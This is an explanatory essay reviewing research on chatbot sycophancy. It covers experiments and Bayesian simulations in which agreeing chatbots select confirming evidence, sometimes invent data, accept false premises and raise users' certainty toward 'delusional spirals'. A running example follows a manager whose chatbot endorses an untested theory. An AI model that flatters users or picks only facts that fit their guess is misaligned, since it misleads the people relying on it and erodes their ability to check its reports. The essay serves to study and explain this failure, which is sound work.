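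These results come from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), who review the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that unmodified chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. This is an important limitation because most people use unmodified chatbots. Opinions on gun control also can't be scored as right or wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people who became more certain also became more accurate. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle with a right answer, a rule about numbers that people had to find. An ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence without helping them find the rule.

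*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people interpret a particular event, which is closer to the manager's situation. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, people whose chatbot had endorsed their actions were more convinced that they were in the right, rating themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot had disapproved. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

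The other two experiments, with 1,605 people in total, used Reddit disputes like those in the test by Jain and colleagues. Participants imagined themselves as the writer, who was in the wrong, and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points, perhaps because people change their minds more easily about a stranger's quarrel than about their own.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm, human-sounding style made no difference to how right people felt compared with a neutral, machine-like one. Nor did it matter whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, yet it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often called the agreeing chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest".

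The replies that endorsed people were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission may be how they made people more confident, although the analysis was exploratory. That would fit the finding about one-sided facts, because leaving out the other person's side makes the story simpler and apparently more complete. The manager's chatbot similarly explained how the redesign could drive customers away but left out the price change.

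These differences may come from disapproval rather than agreement, because the experiment compared a chatbot that agreed with one that disapproved. If someone would have rated themselves 5 out of 7 without any conversation, endorsement might raise that to 6 while disapproval had no effect, or disapproval might lower it to 4 while endorsement had no effect. The experiment would find a one-point difference either way. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as implied approval. A chatbot that just does the task may therefore leave the manager feeling that it has accepted the theory.

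### Whether people see through it

People can discount agreement when they know the source gives it easily. A reader who knows that a film critic praises almost everything learns little from another good review, and a chatbot user could treat the chatbot's agreement the same way.

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that many users do something like this. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help or after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already lean, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further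 apart after talking to a chatbot.

People who talked to the ordinary chatbot ended up closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices usually vary), even though 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. The other 38% evidently influenced them. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share favouring the user's leaning rose to 77% and the convergence largely disappeared, but people did not end up significantly further apart than those who had talked to no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart.

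Participants became more confident in their final decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. On the tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy also improved, by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. They also became more confident on the tasks with no correct answer, where there is no way to tell whether the increase was justified. But the chatbot did not make them more confident in their initial leanings, which would have been the sign of drift.

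Conlon and Schwardmann think that people who are used to chatbots expect some slant and correct for it. As this explanation predicts, participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less. But nobody measured the correction, and frequent users may differ in other ways. The tasks also differed from the manager's problem. Each came with a full description, so the chatbot had most of what it needed to give good advice, whereas the manager told the chatbot about a suspicion but gave it no dates.

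Other evidence suggests that people can recognise sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than ones designed not to be, when psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. This result is hard to reconcile with the participants in the other experiments who called agreeing chatbots unbiased and objective, unless people judge sycophancy and objectivity separately. A person filling in a questionnaire about flattery will be looking for it, but someone absorbed in their own problem may notice that a chatbot is rather eager to please and still think its account of the problem is fair.

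A user who recognises the slant still has to correct for it. The manager would have to decide how much less weight to give the chatbot's account of the pause button because the chatbot tends to agree. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the views of people who trusted the adviser less still shifted just as much.

### From minutes to weeks

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the main exception, reporting a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Participants in three groups each had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none. The prompts described situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep,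 so that uncritical support could do some harm.

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who talked to the neutral one. Their certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks. Unlike participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, they did not come to rate themselves more favourably than the average person. They did, however, increasingly feel that the chatbot understood them.

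The neutral comparison helps explain why studies in this field seem to disagree. Agreement has a large effect when researchers compare it with disapproval or challenge, and a much smaller one when they compare it with neutrality or no conversation. Part of what looks like confidence gained from agreement may be confidence that people would have lost if challenged. Keeping that confidence is still a problem, since a chatbot that asked about the price change might have brought the manager's 55% down to 40%. But this is different from agreement raising it to 90%. Of the experiments on opinions and personal conflicts, only those by Rathje and colleagues show agreement raising certainty above its starting level.

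The three-week experiment does not show whether confidence in one interpretation builds up over a long conversation. The software erased the chat history after each session, so the chatbot could not build on its replies from earlier sessions. Participants also chose a topic for each session from a list of 16. The flat ratings across twelve sessions are therefore little evidence of what would have happened if someone had discussed the same quarrel in all twelve with a chatbot that remembered every version of it.

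Random assignment lets researchers attribute an effect to the chatbot, but it also means that participants, unlike ordinary users, don't decide which chatbot to use or when to stop. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked their more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. If people who enjoy agreement have the longest conversations, an experiment that gives everybody the same few minutes will underrepresent them.

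An average can also hide large changes in a few people. Suppose one user in twenty drifts by 35 points, as the manager did, and the other nineteen don't change. The average rise would be 1.75 points, which most of these experiments could easily have missed.

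## How selected and repeated support misleads even a careful reasoner

A person could ignore fluent prose and compliments altogether, weigh every reply by the rules of probability, and still end up far too confident. This can happen if they are wrong about how the support reached them. Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence, and it is simplest to use with odds:

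odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose customers who leave the manager's subscription service fill in a short form. If the redesign caused the extra cancellations, 30% of the forms would complain about the account page, and if something else did, 10% would. The manager picks one form at random, and it complains about the page. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that the redesign is the cause rise from 1.2:1 to about 3.7:1, and the manager's confidence rises from 55% to 79%.

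Now suppose that a helpful colleague reads 50 forms and forwards one that complains about the page. It might be the same form, but even if the redesign were not to blame, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of the 50 forms complained about the page. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so the manager should stay at about 55%. A manager who thinks the colleague picked the form at random will get 79%, even with correct arithmetic.

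### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths analysed a chatbot that behaves rather like this colleague. In their account, a person assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses, mentions one of them, and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would take its next example from the world, but a sycophantic one produces an example that would be typical if the mentioned hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know this and updates as if the example had come from the world.

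Write p(h) for the person's confidence in a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) for the probability of seeing example d if h is true. After seeing d, the person's confidence in h should be

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ [sum of p(d | h′) × p(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

The sum in brackets is the probability that the person gave to seeing d. If people mention hypotheses in proportion to their confidence in them, the same sum is also how often the sycophantic chatbot produces d. To average the new confidence over everything the chatbot might produce, we multiply by that frequency, which cancels the sum. Adding up the results for all possible examples then leaves p(h), the confidence the person started with. The evidence cannot change confidence on average because the chatbot produces each example exactly as often as the person expected to see it.

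It can still change the confidence of every individual. Imagine 100 managers who are each 60% confident that the redesign is to blame and 40% confident that a price change is. Sixty of them mention the redesign to the chatbot and 40 mention the price. The chatbot answers with a typical customer complaint. This complaint is about the page 80% of the time if the redesign is to blame, and 20% of the time if the price is. Otherwise, it is about the price.

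Of the 60 who mentioned the redesign, 48 get a complaint about the page, and so do 8 of the other 40. These 56 managers become 86% confident in the redesign. The remaining 44 get a complaint about the price, and their confidence in the redesign falls to 27%, which makes them 73% confident in the price change. The average confidence in the redesign is still 60%, but every manager is now more confident in one theory than they were in either before. After many rounds, about 60 would be nearly certain of the redesign and about 40 nearly certain of the price change, whichever was to blame.

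The average stays level only because the managers mention theories in proportion to their confidence. Real people may mention the theory they favour more often than that. If all 100 managers had asked about the redesign, the average would have risen to 74% after one reply.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. A natural guess is "numbers that go up by two", but the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. After the first round, the sequences came from one of five versions of a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1:

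- The confirming version chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "up by two".
- The disconfirming version chose sequences that broke the guess but obeyed the hidden rule, such as 2-8-14.
- The random version used a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed.
- The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.
- The agreeable version had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

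With the random sequences, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 14.1% with disconfirming sequences, 11.8% with the agreeable chatbot, 8.4% with confirming sequences and 5.9% with the default chatbot. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and 5.4 with the default chatbot, but fell by 20.6 with disconfirming sequences and 56.8 with random ones. The fall with random sequences was mostly justified, since about seven in ten of those participants still had the wrong rule.

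The rise of 5.4 points is small, although it came from only two new sequences. The confirming and disconfirming versions did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule, so contradicting a guess may not be enough to help people find it. Someone who sees 2-8-14 can replace "up by two" with "up by equal steps", which is also wrong. Random even numbers probably fit fewer patterns of that kind.

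Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of participants in the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. This can't explain the main difference in confidence, because even if everyone missing from the random group had become 50 points more confident, that group's average would still have fallen by about 40. The abstractness of the task is a more serious limitation, because a sequence of numbers either fits a rule or breaks it, while a single customer's complaint rarely refutes a theory about cancellations.

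### A simulated conversation

Every sequence the confirming chatbot showed was a genuine example of the hidden rule, so a chatbot can mislead people without giving them false information. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by simulating 100-round conversations about a claim that is either true or false, such as "vaccines are safe".

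The simulated user starts with 50% confidence in the false view. In each round the user states an opinion, choosing the false view with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The bot then privately receives two new pieces of data, each of which has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and otherwise favours the false view. The bot reports one of them, and the user updates by Bayes' rule.

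An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever became 99% confident in the false view.

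Each reply that supports the false view multiplies the user's odds on it by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each reply that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. If 12 more replies support the false view than support the truth, the odds grow about 130-fold, and the user's confidence in the false view rises from 50% to just over 99%. This almost never happens with an impartial bot. Spirals became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled, because they received no real data and their first stated opinion largely decided where they ended up.

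The bot in this model has no conclusion of its own to promote. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invented data at random instead of following the user's opinion. The random bot also misled some users, but significantly fewer at every level above zero, so following the user's opinion does harm beyond that of inventing data.

A bot that reports only real data can still support the false view whenever at least one of its two pieces of data favours it, which happens in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). It can support the truth in 84%. Truthful bots therefore misled fewer users than bots that made things up, but still significantly more than impartial ones did, even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. The model's parameters imply that if every reply were selected in this way and the conversation had no time limit, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the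 false view without reading a false statement.

The researchers then simulated users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic and kept estimating how sycophantic it was. These users spiralled much less often. Bots that could make things up caused significantly more spiralling than an impartial bot only when between 10% and 50% of their replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the bots agreed so constantly that users noticed and stopped trusting the replies. Truthful bots misled these users more often than bots that made things up, and significantly more often than impartial bots once at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder for users to detect when the bot selects facts instead of inventing them.

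They compare the warned user to a judge who knows that the prosecutor chooses what to investigate. In the standard example from economics, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who designs the investigation to maximize convictions can get 60% of defendants convicted. Half of those convicted are innocent, even though the judge knows how the investigation works and correctly estimates each defendant's probability of guilt.

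However, the results for warned users are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. A user with the right model of the bot is well calibrated when results are averaged over the degrees of sycophancy they consider possible, so on that average they can become 99% sure of the false view in no more than about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increase can be small, but point out that a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. The much higher rates occur among users who do the arithmetic perfectly but wrongly assume that the bot picks its facts impartially.

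Knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic does not always help real users. Newspapers reported the cases of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

### Counting the same evidence several times

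The simulated user at least receives a new piece of data of known strength in every round, which rarely happens in ordinary conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes, in discussing models that learn from what users tell them, that nobody in natural conversation usually knows exactly how informative a source is. Many replies also contain nothing new. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 36.3% of chatbot messages in the logs of people who had experienced delusional spirals included a summary of what the user had said.

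Suppose the manager has one real piece of evidence, an email with a likelihood ratio of 3 from a customer who left because the pause button had gone. From even odds, this justifies 75% confidence. The manager pastes the email into the conversation. The chatbot summarises it, cites it as the reason for restoring the old page, uses it to explain the annual cost, and mentions it again in the note to the design team. The manager has read about the same customer five times. Counting each mention as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 3 five times, giving 243 to 1, or 99.6% confidence.

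Few people would make this mistake with five copies of an email side by side, but it is easier to make when each version has different wording and a different purpose. People may make it even without those differences. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which one speaker's repeated statements could sound like many people agreeing, even though listeners knew the statements all came from that speaker.

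A person can also double count without any repetition, by treating the chatbot's opinion as independent of their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical model of someone who does this when the two opinions rest partly on the same information. Because of the overlap, the AI has less to add, and the person counts the shared information twice. In the manager's case, the overlap was almost complete, because nearly all the information behind the chatbot's opinion came from the manager.

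Repeated reports can still add some evidence, though. If three colleagues each summarise the same stack of forms, their summaries share any bias in the forms, but each colleague may catch something the others missed. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates what such reports are worth when a source issues three reports on a yes-or-no question, each 65% reliable on its own. The table shows how much three agreeing reports are worth at different levels of dependence, and the confidence they would justify starting from even odds.

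| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

The extra reports lose most of their value well before they become exact copies. Similarly, under standard assumptions, k numerical estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, so five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

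Language models make this kind of mistake too. Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to estimate probabilities from reports that stated which earlier reports they came from. They then added eight reports that only passed on existing evidence and quoted the model's own previous estimate. These reports contained no new evidence, but they changed one model's odds by a factor of 2.7 on average and the other's by 3.0. A change of that size would move a 50% estimate to about 73% or 75%, or equally far in the other direction. Training the models to ignore relayed evidence removed about 90% of the change. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related tendency to treat the amount of evidence as its strength. Most of the models tested preferred whichever option had more positive statements about it.

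Telling a model to count each source only once, an obvious remedy for repeated support, can make its answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave four models this instruction and compared their answers with the exact probabilities. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly and became less accurate because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 became less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. A person would also need to know where each report came from to discount repeated support correctly.

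### Whether a theory that fits together is more likely to be true

By the tenth turn, the manager's suspicion had grown into a set of beliefs that fit together: the pause button explained the cancellations, the cancellations gave the annual cost, and the cost justified bringing back the old page. Philosophers call this kind of fit coherence and have long disagreed about whether it is a reason to believe something. Critics object that beliefs can fit together without any connection to reality, and that any coherent set of beliefs could be contradicted by another that is equally coherent.

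Olsson (2003), in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, traces much of the modern debate to a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each witness alone proves little, but their agreement can make the story highly probable, because witnesses who were wrong would be unlikely to tell the same one. In 1985 Laurence BonJour argued that agreement could make a story highly probable even if the witnesses had no individual credibility, provided they were independent.

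Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that Lewis was right and BonJour wrong on the usual definition of independence. Under that definition, if you already know whether the story is true, hearing one witness doesn't help you predict what the other will say. You can therefore multiply the likelihood ratios of independent witnesses. A witness with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, so agreement among any number of such witnesses changes nothing. Two independent witnesses with a likelihood ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 9, which justifies 90% confidence from even odds. If the second witness only repeats the first, the combined ratio stays at 3 and the justified confidence at 75%.

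Endorsement from a chatbot that tends to agree is weak evidence on both counts. Suppose the chatbot endorses 90% of its users' true theories and 80% of their false ones. Its first endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which should raise the manager's confidence from 55% to 58%. Once it has endorsed the theory, it will very probably endorse it again in the same conversation, whether the theory is true or false, so later endorsements add almost nothing.

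Even when witnesses are independent and individually somewhat credible, the coherence of their reports is not a reliable guide to truth. In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims and imagined independent, equally reliable witnesses reporting them. One set was more probable if the witnesses were fairly unreliable, and the other if they were more reliable. So no measure of coherence based only on the content of the claims can always give the more probable set the higher score.

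Defenders of coherence give good reasons not to dismiss it in general. According to *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Michael Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence, and Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, argues that those who believe in justification by coherence never had to deny that sources need some credibility of their own. These arguments don't help the manager, because the chatbot's later replies depended on its earlier ones and never on the weekly figures.

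Adding detail can make a story more coherent but less probable. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds "Tweety is a penguin", but all three statements together can't be more probable than the first two. Bovens and Olsson replied that if the detail comes from another witness, that witness's report is new evidence and can make the whole story more probable. The manager's chatbot was not such a witness. "The redesign raised cancellations by hiding the pause button" is a more satisfying explanation than "the redesign raised cancellations", but it can't be more probable.

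### What an outside check changes

The least realistic assumption in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues is that the user talks to the bot for 100 rounds and consults nothing else. Real users have colleagues, search engines and spreadsheets, so the simulated rates don't show how many of them will spiral. The simulation also predicts that users who talk to a sycophantic bot will move towards opposite extremes, whereas the people Conlon and Schwardmann studied ended up closer together after talking to an ordinary chatbot. But those were short conversations about fully described tasks, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

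The simulation is more useful for working out when an outside check would help most. As users of the truthful bot that selects its data in every reply become more confident in the false view, they state it more often, so the bot more often selects data that supports it. Once users are more than about 71% confident, the next reply is more likely than not to support the false view, even though most of the underlying data supports the truth.

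Suppose the user makes one outside check and finds evidence against the false view with a likelihood ratio of about 5, as strong as four opposing replies. If they do this when they are 84% sure of the false view, they fall back to 50%. Their chance of eventually reaching 99% drops from 70% to 15%. If they wait until they are 98% sure, the same evidence takes them to 92%, and their chance of eventually reaching 99% drops only from 99% to 88%. (Chandra and colleagues did not simulate outside checks, but these figures follow from their parameters if the conversation has no time limit.)

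The evidence divides the odds of the false view by the same amount in both cases, but the replies that follow differ. After the early check, the user states the truth half the time, and the bot helps them find support for it. After the late check, they still state the false view 92% of the time, and the replies soon restore their confidence in it. If the replies ignored the user's opinion, the timing of the check wouldn't affect their final confidence, since multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result.

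*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different mathematical model. In that model, sycophantic feedback systematically strengthens a user's initial view once it passes a critical threshold, but genuine outside information can still dislodge the belief. The timing of a check also matters less when the check is strong. Even on the tenth turn, weekly figures that were 100 times as probable if the redesign was not the cause would lower the manager's confidence from 90% to about 8%.

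An outside check only helps if the user makes it, and people may check some replies more than others. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) analyse a company whose chatbot is less reliable on some topic than the company advertises, which the user doesn't know. The company sets the chatbot's general answering policy to make the chatbot look as reliable as possible. Suppose the user expects that the redesign caused ten of the twelve extra cancellations, while the model's best estimate is four. An answer of seven would be sycophantic because it is closer to what the user expects, while two would exaggerate in the other direction.

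If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating. Models with better information depart further from what users already think, so bold answers look well informed. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy makes at least some answers sycophantic, even though it gains nothing directly from agreement. Checking tends to expose less reliable models, and users are less likely to check answers close to what they expect. This result is theoretical, and Cheng and Reshidi assume users' checking habits rather than measure them.

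Checking only the surprising replies would also leave the manager's evidence incomplete, whatever the company intended. The manager might well have opened the weekly figures if the chatbot had blamed the price change. But it blamed the redesign, as the manager expected, and the manager didn't check the figures.

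## Why the checks that would expose an error are not made

The manager could have opened the weekly figures at any point in the ten turns, and the chatbot could have asked for them. Neither did, although both worked throughout to make sure they understood each other.

### How speakers check that they have understood

In 1989 Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer described conversation as a series of contributions, in each of which one speaker presents something and the other accepts it by showing that they have understood, often just by making a next remark that fits. A listener who isn't sure asks for clarification, and a speaker who notices a misunderstanding repairs it. Clark and Susan Brennan stressed in 1991 that people do this only until they understand each other well enough for their current purpose.

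A listener can accept a remark in this sense without agreeing with it. But a listener who thinks the remark is false has to say so, because the speaker will normally carry on if the reply makes sense and raises no objection.

Researchers call these moves grounding acts, and chatbots have tended to make few of them. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations involving a teacher, an emotional supporter or a fundraiser, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message from the same history. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support conversations, humans asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages, while the model did so in 11% and never asked a clarifying question.

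The same researchers blamed preference training for part of the gap. In one open model's supportive messages, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% after this training, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Both changes were close to the margin of error. If they are real, the model signalled understanding more often after training and asked fewer questions.

The effect on users is visible in real chat logs. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a model to label conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. In their paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, they compared these with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The table gives each behaviour as a share of that speaker's turns.

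| Behaviour | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding or restates a request | about 23% | about 7% |
| Assistant answers more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that chatbots asked for clarification a third as often as their users. But the human assistants asked for it no more often than the chatbots, perhaps because they handled narrow tasks such as booking a hotel, where less can go wrong. Chatbots and human assistants differed more in how often they asked follow-up questions. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. With a chatbot, the user does nearly all the asking, so a question that doesn't occur to the user will probably go unasked.

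Trouble in one turn also predicted trouble in the next. In WildChat, 12% of opening turns contained a correction or restatement, but the chance rose to 30% when the previous turn had contained one. In Bing Chat it rose from 8% to 32%. This doesn't prove that one failure causes the next, since a vague request or a hard task could produce both. Similarly, the chance that a WildChat turn built on mutual understanding rose from 32% to 47% when the previous turn had done so. The manager's conversation was successful in this sense.

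The models in these logs have since been replaced, but later tests found similar habits. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten models and found that they tended to answer too early instead of asking for clarification, and did substantially worse as conversations grew longer. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models rarely take the first step in clearing up a misunderstanding and usually leave it to people.

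### How an untested premise becomes shared

When the manager asked what lost-pause churn cost in a year, the question included the assumption that the redesign was losing customers, which linguists call a presupposition. If the listener just answers the question, the presupposition joins the common ground, the things both speakers now treat as settled.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested how models respond to false presuppositions about German politics. One question asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD for opposing permanent border controls, which the party supports. GPT-4o went along with the false premise in 41% of its replies and rejected it in 38%, and the rest were unclear. Of two small open models, Mistral went along with it in 64% of replies and rejected it in 10%, while Llama mostly gave unclear answers.

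Ignorance explains only part of this. The researchers also asked about each policy directly, six times. Even where GPT-4o got all six answers right, it consistently rejected the false premise in only 53% of cases. It also answered direct questions correctly more often when the right answer was yes (90%) than when it was no (64%). Where its knowledge was weak, the most common outcome was that it accepted the premise every time. The manager's chatbot was in that position because it had no dates it could use to contradict the question. Newer models may well do better with political facts that they know.

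Shared vocabulary can also make two speakers seem closer than they are. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players described abstract figures to each other so that the partner could pick the right one from a grid. Pairs of people shortened their descriptions from about 20 words to about six, for example by using a nickname for a figure that looked like a dancer, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Pairs of GPT-5 players kept writing more than 50 words, but their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%.

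Mixed pairs improved too, but only from 54% to about 70%. They reused each other's words less than human pairs did, and GPT-5 often did not use nicknames its partner proposed. In a second experiment, instructions to write short, humanlike descriptions made the mixed pairs somewhat more accurate, but still much less accurate than human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models may interpret the figures differently.

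The players found out after every round whether they had meant the same figure, but the manager and the chatbot got no such feedback about "lost-pause churn". At first the phrase meant customers who would have paused if they had found the button. By the time the two calculated the annual cost, it covered all twelve extra cancellations a week, including any that had nothing to do with pausing. Both kept using the phrase fluently, so nothing in the conversation revealed the change.

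### When feeling understood replaces checking

Asking users what they want, as some chatbots now do, can make them less careful about what the chatbot then tells them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be working within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person received three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the user could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

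People who had answered the questions felt better understood, though their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They spent 55 seconds on average reading the answer, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%), so the questions made them more accepting in general but no better at spotting faults.

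The assistant's questions seem to have made participants more likely to accept wrong answers, especially when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of those answers, compared with 43% of answers with errors about something else. A chatbot that had carefully asked the manager which page had changed might therefore have made the manager less inclined to ask when it changed. However, the questions also led to more personalised answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting an answer that suits one's tastes.

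### Four checks on the evidence

The manager could have tested the theory in at least four ways:

- **Reopening the data.** The weekly figures show when the rise began.
- **Deriving a prediction that could fail.** If the new page is to blame, cancellations should not have risen among customers who cancel by phone and never see it.
- **Stating a rival explanation.** The manager could have asked what the figures would look like if the price change were the cause.
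- **Asking an independent source.** Someone in finance who had not read the conversation could have said what they thought was happening.

None of these is difficult. A long conversation makes each of them less likely in a different way.

The conversation becomes a substitute for the data. After a few turns it contains a neat version of events, in which the company redesigned a page and cancellations went from 40 to 52. A manager who wants to check something can scroll up and find that all the later messages are consistent with this version, because they were based on it. The weekly dates could have contradicted the theory, but the summary leaves them out and the chatbot never had them.

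Predictions have the same gap. Suppose the rise would have a 95% chance of starting after the launch if the redesign caused it, and a 50% chance if something else did. The manager's confidence that the redesign was the cause would then go from 55% to about 70% if they found that the rise started after the launch, and to about 11% if they found that it started earlier. The chatbot could easily have derived this prediction, but it didn't have the dates, so the manager would have had to leave the conversation to check it.

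The manager's plan did make one prediction, that cancellations would fall once the old page came back. But the result would arrive only after the company had paid for the change, and by then the manager, already 90% confident, would have a position to defend. A fall would also be weak evidence, since cancellations might have fallen without the change.

A rival explanation rarely comes up because each reply leads to the next step. Once there is a theory, the user and the assistant name the problem, estimate its cost and make a plan. Each step makes sense if the theory is true, and none requires anyone to ask whether it is. The rates of over-answering in the logs matter because an assistant that answers the question and then offers to draft the note has suggested what to do next, and drafting the note is easier than thinking of another cause.

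*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that its measure of counter-evidence fell between the early and late turns in all six models, by 65% in Grok 4.1 and by more than 90% in the other five. Some of this decline may be harmless, because a speaker who has raised an objection need not repeat it. But a user who judges the conversation's conclusion by the last few replies will see hardly any reason to doubt it.

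Raising a rival explanation late may not correct the error either. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) argues that an old hypothesis can keep influencing a model after the user has clarified the matter. If the manager had mentioned the price change on the ninth turn, the chatbot might have agreed that it mattered and still produced a plan built around the pause button.

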